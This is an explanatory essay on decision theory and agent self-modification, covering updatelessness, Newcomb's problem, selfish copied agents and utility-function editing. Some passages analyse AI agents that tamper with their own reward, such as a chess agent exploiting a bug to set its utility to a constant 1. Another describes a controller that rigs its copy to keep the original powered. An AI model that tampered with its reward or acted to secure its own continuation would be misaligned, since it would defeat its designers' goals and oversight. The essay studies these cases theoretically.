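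Readers of Nesov's post tried to settle the matter with analogies. One imagined a lottery van calling while you are out, with two tickets left and a $10,000 prize on one of them. Your neighbour buys you a ticket for $100 and it loses. Readers who replied thought you owed him the money, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But you will see your neighbour again, and he would presumably have handed over the winnings whether or not you were the sort of person who repays debts. Neither is true of Omega's game, so the analogy gives less support to paying than it seems to. Other readers imagined Omega asking you to destroy this universe because it would have made ten universes go wonderfully if the coin had landed the other way. The calculation has the same form, so an updateless agent that trusts the premises complies. Anyone who actually received such a request should suspect that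 they had gone mad, but even if we stipulate that you are sane and Omega is honest, few people would accept that you should comply.

Refusing to pay is harder to defend in a symmetrical game, where Omega asks for $10 whichever way the coin lands and then gives the agent $100 if it would have paid on the other side. An agent that always pays is certain to make $90, and one that always refuses is certain to make nothing, so bad luck can't explain the refuser's worse result. An evidential agent will pay in this game if it knows that it treats the two sides alike, because its paying on heads is then evidence that it would have paid on tails, and so it expects the $100. This depends on the symmetry. If Omega asks for $10 on heads and $20 on tails, paying $10 is weaker evidence that the agent would have paid $20.

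### Keeping to a plan

Economists and philosophers argued about plans and updating well before Nesov's post. They call an agent *dynamically consistent* if, after learning something, it still prefers the choice it had planned for that case. In this literature, *consequentialism* means ignoring events that could have happened but didn't, which differs from its meaning in moral philosophy. Galanis (2021) describes dynamic consistency and consequentialism as the two most widely used constraints on how preferences should change with new information.

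In ordinary problems, an agent that maximises expected utility satisfies both dynamic consistency and consequentialism. Hanany and Klibanoff call dynamic consistency the main justification for updating by Bayes' rule, and Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, proves the connection from a small set of axioms. In counterfactual mugging the two constraints conflict, because dynamic consistency requires the agent to pay and consequentialism requires it to refuse.

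The usual results assume a principle called Independence. Dai's *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* explains it as the idea that an agent's preferences about one possible world don't depend on its beliefs about the others. The mugged agent's preferences satisfy Independence, because it wants more money in each world regardless of the other. Omega links the two worlds by making the payment in one depend on the agent's response in the other. The economists, by contrast, disagreed about agents whose own preferences link the worlds.

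Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, traces the main positions. Strotz suggested in 1956 that, in choices without uncertainty, an agent can't carry out a plan its later preferences oppose unless it has a binding device. A "sophisticated" agent therefore predicts what it will do later and picks the best plan it will follow. Hammond showed in 1988 that dynamic consistency and consequentialism together essentially force an agent to maximise expected utility. To defend other preferences, Karni and Safra took Strotz's side and gave up dynamic consistency, while Machina and McClennen gave up consequentialism. Machina and McClennen defended *resolute choice*, in which the agent picks the best of all its strategies at the start and follows it through without a binding device. Asano and Kojima (2018) look for a middle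 course in *Consequentialism and Dynamic Consistency in Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, where they derive two updating rules from weakened forms of dynamic consistency.

In the mugging, a sophisticated agent foresees that it will refuse to pay, so it signs a binding contract if someone offers one before the toss. Otherwise, it gives up the $45. A resolute agent pays. Its method is the same as UDT 1.1's, apart from the predictor.

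Machina's best-known example involves no predictor. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then points out that his mother prefers a toss to simply giving Abigail the treat, so she should toss again. If she ignored what might have happened, she would have to agree, after this toss and every later one. She gives Abigail the treat because Benjamin had a chance to win, even though the branch in which he wins didn't happen.

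A consequentialist can reply that the mother has left too much out of her description of the outcomes. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her", and if outcomes include their history, the mother can update without trouble. This seems right for her, since her concern for fairness is about how Abigail came to get the treat. The reply doesn't help with Omega, because the agent doesn't particularly care about having been fair to its other self, and redescribing the heads world doesn't add $100 to it.

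Resolute agents also have to settle what they would have done in the branch that didn't happen. In Wakker's example, a gambler likes certainty in a way that expected utility can't represent. On either side of a coin toss, the gambler can take $40 or a 50% chance of $100. By a standard formula for such preferences, taking the $40 on both sides scores 25.7, gambling on both scores 24.2, and doing one of each scores 23.9. The two-button problem has the same structure. Suppose heads had also offered a gamble with a $112 prize, so the gambler planned to gamble on both sides, but that option then disappears. If the coin lands heads and the gambler holds the tails choice fixed, gambling looks better, by 24.2 to 23.9. A gambler who reconsiders both choices together takes the $40. Wakker found that economists routinely held the other choice fixed, and argued that resolute choice requires reconsidering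 both.

He also says the main drawback is that a resolute agent's present choice may depend on everything that could have happened in its past but didn't, which makes the calculation intractable. Machina answered that the agent can ignore possibilities from long ago once their influence has faded. How much a limited agent can safely ignore is a separate problem.

Updating also has the drawback that it can make ignorance valuable. If Omega lets the agent answer before finding out how the coin fell, an agent that updates will agree to pay on heads, since that answer is worth $45. It would therefore spend nearly $45 to avoid looking at the coin first. A resolute or updateless agent can look, because it will give the same answer either way. Economists have a similar dispute about people who dislike unknown probabilities. Al-Najjar and Weinstein objected that such people may turn down free information.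 Siniscalchi replied in *Two out of three ain't bad* that this reflects a basic trade-off in such preferences, not irrationality.

### Whose prior the successor gets

An agent that updates until it can rewrite itself will not install a fully updateless successor. Suppose Omega tossed one coin on Monday and will toss another on Thursday, with the usual payments for each. On Tuesday the agent gets access to its own code. It knows that Monday's coin landed heads and that Omega hasn't yet asked for the $10. A successor that pays for both coins is worth −$10 + $45 = $35. One that pays only for Thursday's coin is worth $45, so the agent installs that one. On Sunday, with the same utility function, it would have installed a successor that pays for both, which was then worth $90. A value specification that includes a prior therefore determines a successor only if it also specifies which time the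 prior comes from. *Open-minded updatelessness* calls the point from which an agent decides to stop updating "time 0".

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* accepts this result, and holds that an agent should become updateless with respect to the prior it has when it makes the change. In the comments, Dai found it odd that updating should be correct if nearly every agent in the universe will have descended from one that gave up updating. The author replied that those agents stopped updating because a predecessor bound them, and that nobody has bound him. Dai then asked why the moment of the change should matter so much. Someone might resolve today to become updateless later, using today's prior. When that day came, they could reason that they would have made the same resolution at fifteen if they had known about it, and use their prior from that age instead. A person doesn't run a fixed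 decision theory that would rule this out. The author answered that, from one's present perspective, it is not a mistake to fail to serve a plan one's younger self never made.

Going further back also means relying on a less informed prior. Another commenter asked whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have had the power to permanently set their outlook. *In defense of open minded UDT* raises a related worry that an updateless agent with a broad prior may never learn, because some strange world in that prior will always contain a god whose orders seem worth obeying. A reply under the post points out that ordinary Bayesians have this problem too. Someone who starts out confident that a god rewards people after death for not eating apples will avoid apples all their life. But an ordinary Bayesian can stop obeying a god once the evidence has ruled that god out, while an updateless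 agent still takes the god into account if it would have rewarded the agent for what the agent does in this world.

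## A causal reasoner who expects to be predicted

Two agents with the same utility function and the same probabilities can still install different successors because they decide by different rules. *Evidential decision theory* scores an action by how well things go, on average, given that the agent takes it. *Causal decision theory* scores an action by what it would bring about. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the evidential score as E(U | A = a), the average utility U given that the action A is a. The causal score is E(U(a)), the average utility if something outside the agent set the action to a without changing anything the action doesn't affect.

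The two scores differ when a gene makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer. Suppose smoking itself is pleasant and harmless. Smokers still get cancer more often, so an agent that takes its own smoking as a sign of the gene may give smoking a low score and abstain, though abstaining has no effect on the gene. A causal agent smokes. Sjölander considers this case relatively uncontroversial, whereas Newcomb's problem is disputed.

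### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already examined the agent and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. An evidential agent values the opaque box alone at 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and both boxes at 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000, so it takes only the opaque box. It would do the same at any accuracy above 50.05%. A causal agent reasons that the million is either there or not. If it is there with probability p, the opaque box is worth $1,000,000 × p and both boxes are worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, so the agent takes both.

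*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) argues that causal decision theory gives the right answer in every version of Newcomb's problem, which still has no consensus answer after fifty-seven years of debate. A predictor could do better than chance by using ordinary statistical patterns in people's histories, and Neal thinks that taking both boxes is clearly right once we picture such a predictor concretely. Neal also insists that the agent must have ample time to think after the predictor fills the boxes, because earlier thinking might causally influence the prediction. An agent that can rewrite itself before the boxes are filled can causally influence the prediction.

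### Before and after noon

Suppose a causal agent gets access to its own code at noon and will face the two boxes that evening. A perfectly accurate predictor examines the agent at either eleven or one. If the examination was at eleven, the predictor worked out from the original code what the agent would install at noon and what that successor would do. The successor will know when the examination took place, so the agent has to specify what it should do in each case.

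| Examination | Successor takes | Value by the causal agent's calculation | Value by an updateless agent's calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At one | Opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| At one | Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| At eleven | Opaque box only | $1,000,000 × p | $1,000,000 |
| At eleven | Both boxes | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 | $1,000 |

For the one o'clock examination, the new code causes the prediction, so the causal agent installs a program that takes one box. For the eleven o'clock examination, nothing the agent does at noon can change the prediction, so it adds an exception that makes the successor take both boxes. An agent that knows itself well will put p close to zero and expect to leave with $1,000, but it still calculates that adding the exception gains it $1,000. If it is certain that nobody examined it before noon, the exception doesn't change its expected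 utility, so its values don't determine whether to include it.

If the same agent had gained access to its code at ten, it would have installed a program that takes one box in both cases. The successor therefore depends on when the rewrite happens. Arbital's *Son of CDT* says the instant of its creation has "magical significance" for such a successor, and adds that any agents the successor builds will keep the same dividing line. A program built years later would still choose based on whether the predictor's knowledge came from before or after that noon.

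An updateless agent takes one box in both cases and collects the million each time. It treats the prediction at eleven as depending on what its program does, because the predictor was working out that program's output. An evidential agent that rewrites itself at noon would also choose a program that takes one box in both cases here, because installing it is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw it. The causal and evidential agents can agree on the chance that the box is full, and that agents who install one-boxing programs find it full, but they disagree about whether that correlation should count in choosing a program.

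Choosing a whole policy under the prior isn't enough to remove the exception. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) find that a version of causal decision theory that selects policies before updating still mishandles predictions based on an agent's earlier code, because it doesn't assume that identical algorithms give identical outputs wherever they run. In McAllister's formula, M(f, E) has to include that logical connection as well as the physical effects of running f.

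The same shift happens without a predictor. Soares and Fallenstein describe a causal agent about to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Before the copying, the agent would rewrite itself to cooperate, since both copies would inherit the change and it would get 2 instead of 1. After the copying, each copy treats the other's move as fixed. If the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so neither copy rewrites itself. Soares and Fallenstein say that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout, and that preferences determine a best action only when combined with a way of working out what each action would lead to. They call this combination an *optimization target*.

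### Blackmail with an old copy

The eleven o'clock case is more than one missed opportunity, because anyone who holds a copy of the agent's original code can create such a case at any time. Reading an old copy at one o'clock is causally no different from having read it at eleven.

Soares and Fallenstein use a blackmail case to illustrate this. A researcher has the original code of a wealthy trading program and can release a virus that would cost each of them $150 million unless the program pays $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the program will pay. The program knows all this and can still rewrite itself before the researcher decides.

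A program that would refuse to pay is safe, since the researcher would foresee the refusal and hold back. But the causal agent leaves itself unchanged, because it calculates that changing its present code has no effect on the researcher's reasoning, which is about the old code. If the agent is sure that the old code describes an agent that pays, it expects the virus to come anyway, and then refusing costs $150 million while paying costs $100 million. It would even give up $49 million to avoid being changed into an agent that refuses. Rewriting itself earlier wouldn't help either, because the original code was already fixed when the agent first ran.

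Neal's argument about very accurate predictors gives the causal agent a reason to choose one box. Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the person's thoughts, and that on a functionalist view of consciousness the person couldn't then tell whether they were the original or the simulation. A simulated agent that chooses one box causes the money to go into it. In the eleven o'clock case, if an agent at noon thought it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the simulation, choosing one box would gain it about $1,000 on average from the possibility that it is the simulation and lose it about $999 from the possibility that it is the original. Choosing one box is better on average whenever that chance is above 1 in 1,001, provided that the simulated agent cares how much the real one receives.

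This repair depends on how the predictor works. A predictor that proves a theorem about the agent's code, or spots a statistical pattern, never runs anything that the agent could mistake itself for. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) raises the possibility that the agent should identify with the prediction even when nobody simulates the agent. That would bring causal agents closer to the policy they would have committed to in advance, but they would have to believe they might be located in something that may be only a line in a proof.

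### Is the successor worth trusting?

Decision theorists use "son of X" for whatever an agent of type X would turn itself into, so the program with the noon exception is a son of CDT. Some find such successors an unsatisfying basis for a theory. They are hard to reason about, because one has to work out what X would build and then what that less familiar agent would do. They are also badly motivated, because anyone with good reasons to favour the successor's way of deciding would presumably describe it directly, without mentioning the agent that produced it.

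These successors are hard to reason about even in small cases. The causal agent's successor takes one box after noon only because the agent expected predictors who reward that choice. If the agent had expected someone to pay a fortune to programs whose names begin with A, it might have installed one of those, whatever else that program did. A fairness assumption excludes such payments, but then the description "son of CDT" covers only agents that expect fair problems.

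The natural reply is that self-modification is one more action, and it is unclear why it should need a separate theory. If we trust X's decisions, we should trust its decision to replace itself, and if we don't, we have a problem whether or not it rewrites itself. This seems right for someone who accepts causal decision theory, who can endorse the exception for eleven o'clock as readily as taking both boxes. It doesn't help someone who thinks the trading program should refuse the blackmailer, because the rewrite doesn't correct the program's failure to refuse.

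Demski and colleagues consider it a flaw in a decision theory if the theory recommends switching to a different one, and they cite causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem as an example. A two-boxer can answer that choosing a program at ten and choosing boxes in the evening are different decisions with different effects. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but the two-boxer thereby concedes that an agent built to face predictors should not keep deciding causally. The agent's builder also still faces the practical question of when the first rewrite will take place.

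### What an evidential agent hands on

Evidential agents have a different problem, because rewriting oneself may be evidence of different things than acting later. In an example from Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Alice and Bob each choose a successor. The successors then play a game where each can pay $1 to send the other side $10.

Alice can install either a program that never pays or an updateless evidential program that uses her prior. She thinks there is an even chance that Bob will install the corresponding updateless program, and she is almost certain that the two updateless programs would act alike. Under her updateless program, the expected value of paying would therefore be −$1 + ½ × $10 = $4, compared with $0 for not paying, so the program would pay.

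But Alice believes her choice of successor is no evidence about Bob's choice or about what his successor will do. If his updateless program would pay, she expects $5 from his side whichever program she installs. Her program would net $4 by paying and $5 by not paying, so she installs the one that never pays. If Bob has the same beliefs and also installs a program that never pays, both get nothing, although two paying programs would have earned them $9 each.

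Finnveden concludes that an evidential agent wants its successor to help those whose choices correlate with the original agent's choice, and to ignore any new correlations the successor acquires. The argument assumes that neither side observes or predicts the other's choice. If Alice and Bob could see which program the other had installed, installing the updateless one would be far more attractive.

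The same argument applies to updateless agents that use evidential reasoning. An act can correlate with different things elsewhere than an earlier self-modification that forces it, even if both have the same effect on the agent's behaviour. For example, a person's decision about what to program into a machine may correlate with other people's decisions, while the machine's decisions a thousand years later, made with vastly more computing power, may correlate mainly with those of other machines of its kind. If the person doesn't want the machine to act on those later correlations, they have a reason to install something other than an updateless program.

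Demski and colleagues rule this out in one of their theorems by assuming what they call Fine-Grained Fairness. Under this assumption, a self-modification has the same expected utility as an action that looks identical from outside, given that the agent's policy already includes the response the modification would force. For Alice, installing a program that pays would have to be as good as discovering that her program pays anyway. It isn't, because only the discovery would be evidence about Bob's program.

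One defense of the assumption is that the timing of a decision is just a detail of how the agent computes its policy, which a fair problem should ignore. That is reasonable as a condition for a clean theorem. But the assumption doesn't settle the much harder question of whether a real agent's correlations would hold after such a large change in what it knows and how it thinks.

### Programs the agent will not install

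The agent in the five-and-ten problem took five dollars instead of ten because of a misleading proof about the option it rejected. An agent comparing successors can make the same mistake about a program it won't install. Making the agent slightly uncertain of its choice may not help. If it expects to install the better program only when a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits, it will associate that program with being damaged and score it badly. Occasional random trials would supply real evidence, but Garrabrant, in the comments under *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), points out that some trials are irreversible, such as an agent shutting itself off. He also discusses a "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it will take some action does something else. If its logic proves only truths, the agent can never prove in advance which bill it will take, and with enough time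 it proves that the five pays $5 and the ten pays $10. The rule works for agents that search for proofs in a complete and orderly way, but Garrabrant warns that a less orderly search can still reach the misleading proof in another way.

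## A selfish agent about to be copied

Two agents that both want a greenhouse to thrive can share a utility function. If each instead wants pleasure for itself, both can say "I want pleasure", but they rank outcomes differently because "I" refers to a different agent. Philosophers call words such as "I", "here" and "now" *indexicals*, and values that can't be stated without such words are *indexical values*.

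Suppose a machine will copy a selfish agent tonight. Tomorrow a fair coin will pick one of the two copies, and that copy will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Both copies will run whatever program the agent installs tonight. Wei Dai gives this example, without the coin, in the discussion under his post *Where do selfish values come from?*, as an objection to selfishness that may be easier to accept than counterfactual mugging.

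| What the chooser does | Value to the agent tonight | Value to the chooser tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Gives 2 units to the other copy | ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1 | 0 |
| Takes 1 unit for itself | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 | 1 |

Tonight the agent regards each copy as equally likely to be its future self, so it prefers a program that gives. It would sacrifice anything less than half a unit to install one. If it leaves its selfish program in place, the chooser will take 1 unit over nothing.

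Someone who refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging can argue that the other world doesn't exist. That argument isn't open to the chooser here, because the other copy is in the next room and would actually receive the 2 units.

Correlation between the copies would give a selfish evidential agent a reason to give only if both had to choose. Two givers would then get 2 units each and two takers only 1 each, so an agent that expected its copy to match it would give. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong 2017) extends this kind of cooperation to agents that aren't identical. Its agents look for a *self-confirming linking*, a belief about how their decisions are related that comes true if they all hold it. For two copies, "we will choose alike" is such a belief, but "we will choose differently" is not. When only one copy chooses, there is no second choice to link to,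 and neither a causal nor an evidential chooser has a selfish reason to give.

The conflict depends on how the agent divides its concern tonight. If a share w of it goes to the copy that will choose, taking is worth w and giving is worth 2(1 − w), so giving is better only when w is below 2/3. Suppose the machine leaves the original body where it is, builds the copy next door, and always lets the original body choose. An agent that identifies with its body then has w = 1, so tonight it wants the chooser to take the unit, which is also what the chooser will want tomorrow.

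### Three designs for selfishness

Dai describes three ways to build a selfish agent, which we can call the *perception design*, the *description design* and the *narrowing design*. In the perception design, utility depends on what the agent itself perceives. His example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises the reward it receives through its own input. People are similar in that each person feels only their own pleasures and pains. In the description design, the agent's maker writes a detailed description of the agent into a fixed utility function over states of the world. In the narrowing design, the utility function is also about the world, but it changes. The agent begins by caring about everyone, and after each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

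The perception agent and the narrowing agent both want to replace themselves before the copying. Tonight, the perception agent's future input might be either copy's, so it values giving at 1. Tomorrow, the chooser's future input will be only its own, so it will take instead of giving. The narrowing agent cares about both copies as long as they have observed the same things. "You are the chooser" is an observation the other copy hasn't made, so the chooser then stops caring about the other copy. For similar reasons, both designs refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging.

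The description agent does not want to change. Its description was fixed before the copying and fits both copies equally well, so the copy that chooses values 2 units for the other copy as much as 2 units for itself, and it gives. The agent still favors itself over strangers, but not over its copy.

Several readers doubted that AIXI was a good example. AIXI considers only computable worlds and is itself uncomputable, so no world it considers can contain AIXI or a copy of it. One reply instead uses a simpler agent that considers just two worlds, one for each side of the mugger's coin, and refuses to pay once it has seen how the coin landed.

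Dai thinks people can't have started out as description agents, because nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain. People may be perception agents or narrowing agents, or they may have started as one of these and since turned themselves into description agents.

A selfish agent could object that its values never change, because it has always cared about what happens to itself and tomorrow will simply learn which copy that is. One reader of Dai's post developed this into a proposal in which the agent treats selfishness as a goal it doesn't fully know yet, and learns more about who it is from each observation. Such an agent has no reason to freeze its present values, since they are only its best guess so far at that goal.

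But ordinary learning doesn't work like this. An agent that expects to learn something useful is usually glad to let its later self act on it, but here the agent would lose half a unit by doing so. Two people who disagree about an ordinary question can often settle it by pooling what they know, while the two copies would still disagree about who should get the pleasure even if they told each other everything. The reader who made the proposal thought it amounted to the description design anyway, with a fixed probability for each agent one might turn out to be.

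### Freezing and rewinding

A narrowing agent that can edit its code will want to stop narrowing. By its present values, the best successor is one that keeps those values, so the agent *freezes* them. Dai points out that a person might instead decide that letting observations change their values was a mistake, and want to *rewind* to what they valued before. If they rewound to before their first observation, they would no longer be selfish at all.

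Suppose the machine makes four copies of a narrowing agent and puts them in four dark rooms. Two of the rooms have blue walls and two have green, and each colour has a room 1 and a room 2. When the lights come on, each copy sees the colour of its walls, and later it sees the number on its door. The experimenter then offers the copy in blue room 1 three options: 3 units of pleasure for itself, 2 units for each copy in a blue room, or 1.5 units for each of the four copies.

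In the dark, this copy cares equally about all four copies. After seeing the walls, it cares about the two copies in blue rooms, and after seeing the number, it cares only about itself. It could freeze its values at any of these three stages.

| When the values freeze | What the successor chooses | Value by the values held in the dark | Value by the values held after the colour | Value by the values held after the number |
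|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the dark | 1.5 for all four | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| After the colour | 2 for each blue room | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| After the number | 3 for itself | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In each of the last three columns, the highest figure belongs to the successor whose values that column uses. Each successor would therefore stay as it is if it could rewrite itself again. All three are reflectively stable, even though they choose different options.

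The same is true of many agents that aren't selfish. The general reason, discussed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), is that an agent wants its future self to work towards the same goal. A program that cares only about tomatoes would not choose to become one that cares only about cucumbers, or the reverse. Requiring stability rules out the narrowing agent but leaves a candidate for every fixed goal an agent could have.

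If the agent in blue room 1 simply maximises expected utility, it freezes whatever values it has when it first gets access to its code. The successor therefore depends on when the agent happens to get that access, as it did for the causal agent in Newcomb's problem. The agent never rewinds, because after seeing its door number it values the successor from the dark at 1.5 and the selfish one at 3. To prefer rewinding, it would need some standard besides its present values. Dai thinks people do have such a standard, which he calls "normativity" or "philosophy" and describes as mysterious.

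Rewinding has some appeal in this example. A copy that sees a 1 on its door hasn't learned anything about the other three that would make their pleasure matter less, so its loss of interest in them looks more like a side effect of how its maker built it than like a discovery. But people also care more about a child when they learn that the child is theirs, and few would call that a mistake. An observation can change what someone cares about without giving them evidence that the old concern was wrong, and it isn't obvious that they should want to undo every such change.

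It is also unclear how far back an agent should rewind its values. The copy in blue room 1 would return to values it held when it was in the dark, but a person who rewinds to before their first observation adopts values they never held. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni makes a similar objection to some arguments for updateless reasoning, because no one had an earlier self that wondered, before existing, whether it would exist.

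Dai also mentions that an agent could keep its "irrational" way of deciding because it values not having too alien a decision theory. An agent that expects to be one of two copies can consistently do this if it values staying as it is more than the half unit it would lose. But almost any design becomes stable once the agent cares enough about keeping it, so this doesn't favour selfishness over anything else.

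Some philosophers would say that nothing is wrong with the chooser. Hedden argues in *Time-slice rationality* that, when we judge whether someone is rational, the relation between one person at two different times is not importantly different from the relation between two people. DiGiovanni presents a view of counterfactual mugging in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, and elsewhere extends it to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes. On this view, a later self that hasn't been bound to take one box makes no mistake by taking both. Merely intending to take one box doesn't bind the later self, any more than endorsing a social norm obliges other people to follow it.

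By the same reasoning, the chooser makes no mistake in taking the unit, nor would it have been a mistake for the agent to try to prevent this the night before. That seems a coherent answer to the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't settle which successor the agent should choose, because the best successor depends on the moment of evaluation and no moment takes priority over the others.

### A value that points at its owner

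One reader answered Dai's point about newborns by saying that a value can point at the agent that holds it without describing that agent. The reader compared such a value to a file offset, a number that gives the position of some data on a computer. The number still leads to the same data if you move the whole computer, but it leads to something else if you copy only the number to another computer.

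This could explain how a newborn can be selfish, but it is less useful to an agent choosing a successor, because copying can change what the pointer refers to. Skalse (2018), in *Two agents can have the same source code*, notes that agents with identical code can still optimise different utility functions. In a comment there, Robert Miles attributes this to words like "me" in the code. "Maximise the resources that I have control over" gives each agent a different goal. Armstrong's example is two nationalists from different countries who both believe in "my country right or wrong". Their preferences are identical until we replace "my country" with the name of each country, which makes them opposed.

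A selfish agent therefore has to decide whether to copy the pronoun in its goal or replace it with a name for what the pronoun now refers to. Suppose the greenhouse controller wants to keep itself powered and copies its code to a second controller in the shed. If the code contains the instruction "keep this controller powered", the new controller will keep itself powered and may let the old one lose power. If the old controller wants to survive, it should write its own serial number into the instruction. The new controller will then serve the old one and won't be selfish. Another reader of Dai's post raised this possibility by asking about a selfish agent that builds a more powerful AI to care about that agent.

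The agent about to be copied has the same two options. If it passes on the pointer, the chooser takes the unit, which is worth 0.5 to the agent tonight. If it instead follows the pointer tonight, it passes on a description of what it finds. That description fits both copies, so the chooser gives, which is worth 1.

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai writes that indexical values are not reflectively consistent, and that updateless decision theory (UDT) "solves" this problem only by assuming that the agent has no such values. The assumption is built into UDT's utility function. In McAllister's formula, U(E) takes a complete history of the world and returns a number, but it has no input for which agent in that history is "me". People seem to have indexical values anyway, and Dai doesn't know what they should do about it.

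UDT allows an agent to favour one copy over another, provided the preference is fixed. Suppose both copies run a program that counts the first copy's pleasure three times as heavily as the second's. If the first copy is the chooser, taking is worth 3 and giving is worth 2, so it takes. If the second is the chooser, taking is worth 1 and giving is worth 6, so it gives. The copies never disagree, and neither wants to change the program. But an agent that cares equally about both copies tonight values this program at only 0.75, and a program that always gives at 1.

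In 2024 comments on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, Dai extended his doubt about updating to indexical values, since few agents would still have them. He said he was still in essentially the same position as when he wrote the original post. DiGiovanni replied that he didn't see why the rarity of such values should affect his own.

### Two kinds of selfishness

Even the goal "everything to me" can be too vague to determine what an agent should choose. Armstrong points out that a selfish agent must at least value some close future version of itself, since otherwise we could hardly say that it makes decisions. He calls an agent *physically selfish* if it values only the version that is physically continuous with it, and *psychologically selfish* if it goes by psychological continuity instead. A psychologically selfish agent also values an identical agent that exists in its place,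 but not one that exists alongside it.

To show that the difference matters, Armstrong imagines a machine that tosses a fair coin. On tails it creates two identical agents, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, in separate rooms. On heads it creates only one of them, each with an even chance. Every agent it creates can buy a coupon for £X that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The agents don't know how the coin landed, and because they are identical they all make the same choice. These are the results for Beauty if they buy:

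| World | Probability | Physically selfish Beauty | Psychologically selfish Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −X | −X |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −X |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − X | 1 − X |

For the physically selfish Beauty, buying at price X is worth ½ − ¾X, so she buys at any price below about 67p. For the psychologically selfish Beauty, it is worth ½ − X, so she buys only below 50p. At 60p, only the physically selfish Beauty buys, although both would say they care only about themselves. To derive decisions from these figures, Armstrong has to assume that agents should decide alike whenever the possible joint choices and their utilities are the same. He acknowledges that a causal decision theorist could object, and suggests that selfish agents might accept the assumption as a deal that benefits them all.

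Armstrong concludes that selfishness is "not a stable concept", because agents that can change their definition of it will have a motive to do so. That is true of the agent in Dai's example, which would gain half a unit by caring about both copies, but not of every selfish agent. A physically selfish agent whose own body will do the choosing wants the same thing before and after the copying. If the machine instead took that body apart and built two new ones, the agent would value neither copy, and its selfishness would give it no reason to prefer one program for them over another.

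## An agent that can edit its own utility function

A selfish agent may want to change its goal because the "me" in that goal can come to mean something else. An agent whose goal doesn't mention itself seems to have no such reason. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any intelligent agent would try to preserve its goals, so that its later versions keep working towards them. Everitt and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem and described two kinds of agent for which the argument fails.

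### A move and an edit

In their model, the agent acts at each step and then receives a *percept*, the input the world sends back. Every action combines a move in the world with a choice of what will govern the agent at the next step, which is a policy in one version of the model and a utility function in the other. An agent that does not modify itself chooses the policy or utility function it already has. Learning from experience does not count as self-modification, because a policy already takes the whole history as its input. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer does modify itself in this sense.

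The agent can make any edit at any step. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate its powers, because if an agent declines to use an unlimited ability, the result also covers agents with a limited one. Choosing a utility function need not be more restrictive than choosing a policy, because for any policy there is a utility function that gives 1 when the latest action is the one the policy would take and 0 otherwise. An agent that has this utility function and makes no further edits will follow the policy.

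Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. After each move it receives a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether anyone has just won. Its utility at each step is the latest reward. The designer hopes the agent will look for good moves, but it finds a bug in the interface that lets it set its own utility function to a constant 1 by typing a command.

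### Three ways to value the edit

The agent multiplies utility by a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, for each step it has to wait. If γ is 0.9, a utility of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

Let u be the present utility function and π the policy the agent is evaluating. An action leads to a longer history h′ and installs a new utility function u′ or a new policy π′. If the edit is to the utility function, π′ is the best policy by the new function. Everitt and colleagues consider three formulas for the value Q of the action:

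Hedonistic: Q = E[u′(h′) + γ · V(π, h′)]

Ignorant: Q = E[u(h′) + γ · V(π, h′)]

Realistic: Q = E[u(h′) + γ · V(π′, h′)]

E is the average over the percepts that might follow, and V is the value of everything after that, calculated in the same way. The hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have at that step, while the ignorant and realistic agents score every step with their current one. The ignorant agent assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions even after it installs a new one, but the realistic agent expects the new policy to choose them.

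Suppose good play earns the chess agent an average reward of 0.5 a step. After the edit, every move will seem perfect to it, so it will play carelessly and earn 0.1 a step. In the model the edit doesn't use up a move, so the agent still earns 0.5 at the step when it makes the edit.

| Agent | Value of editing | Value of not editing | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 5 | Edits |
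| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 | 5 | Doesn't edit |

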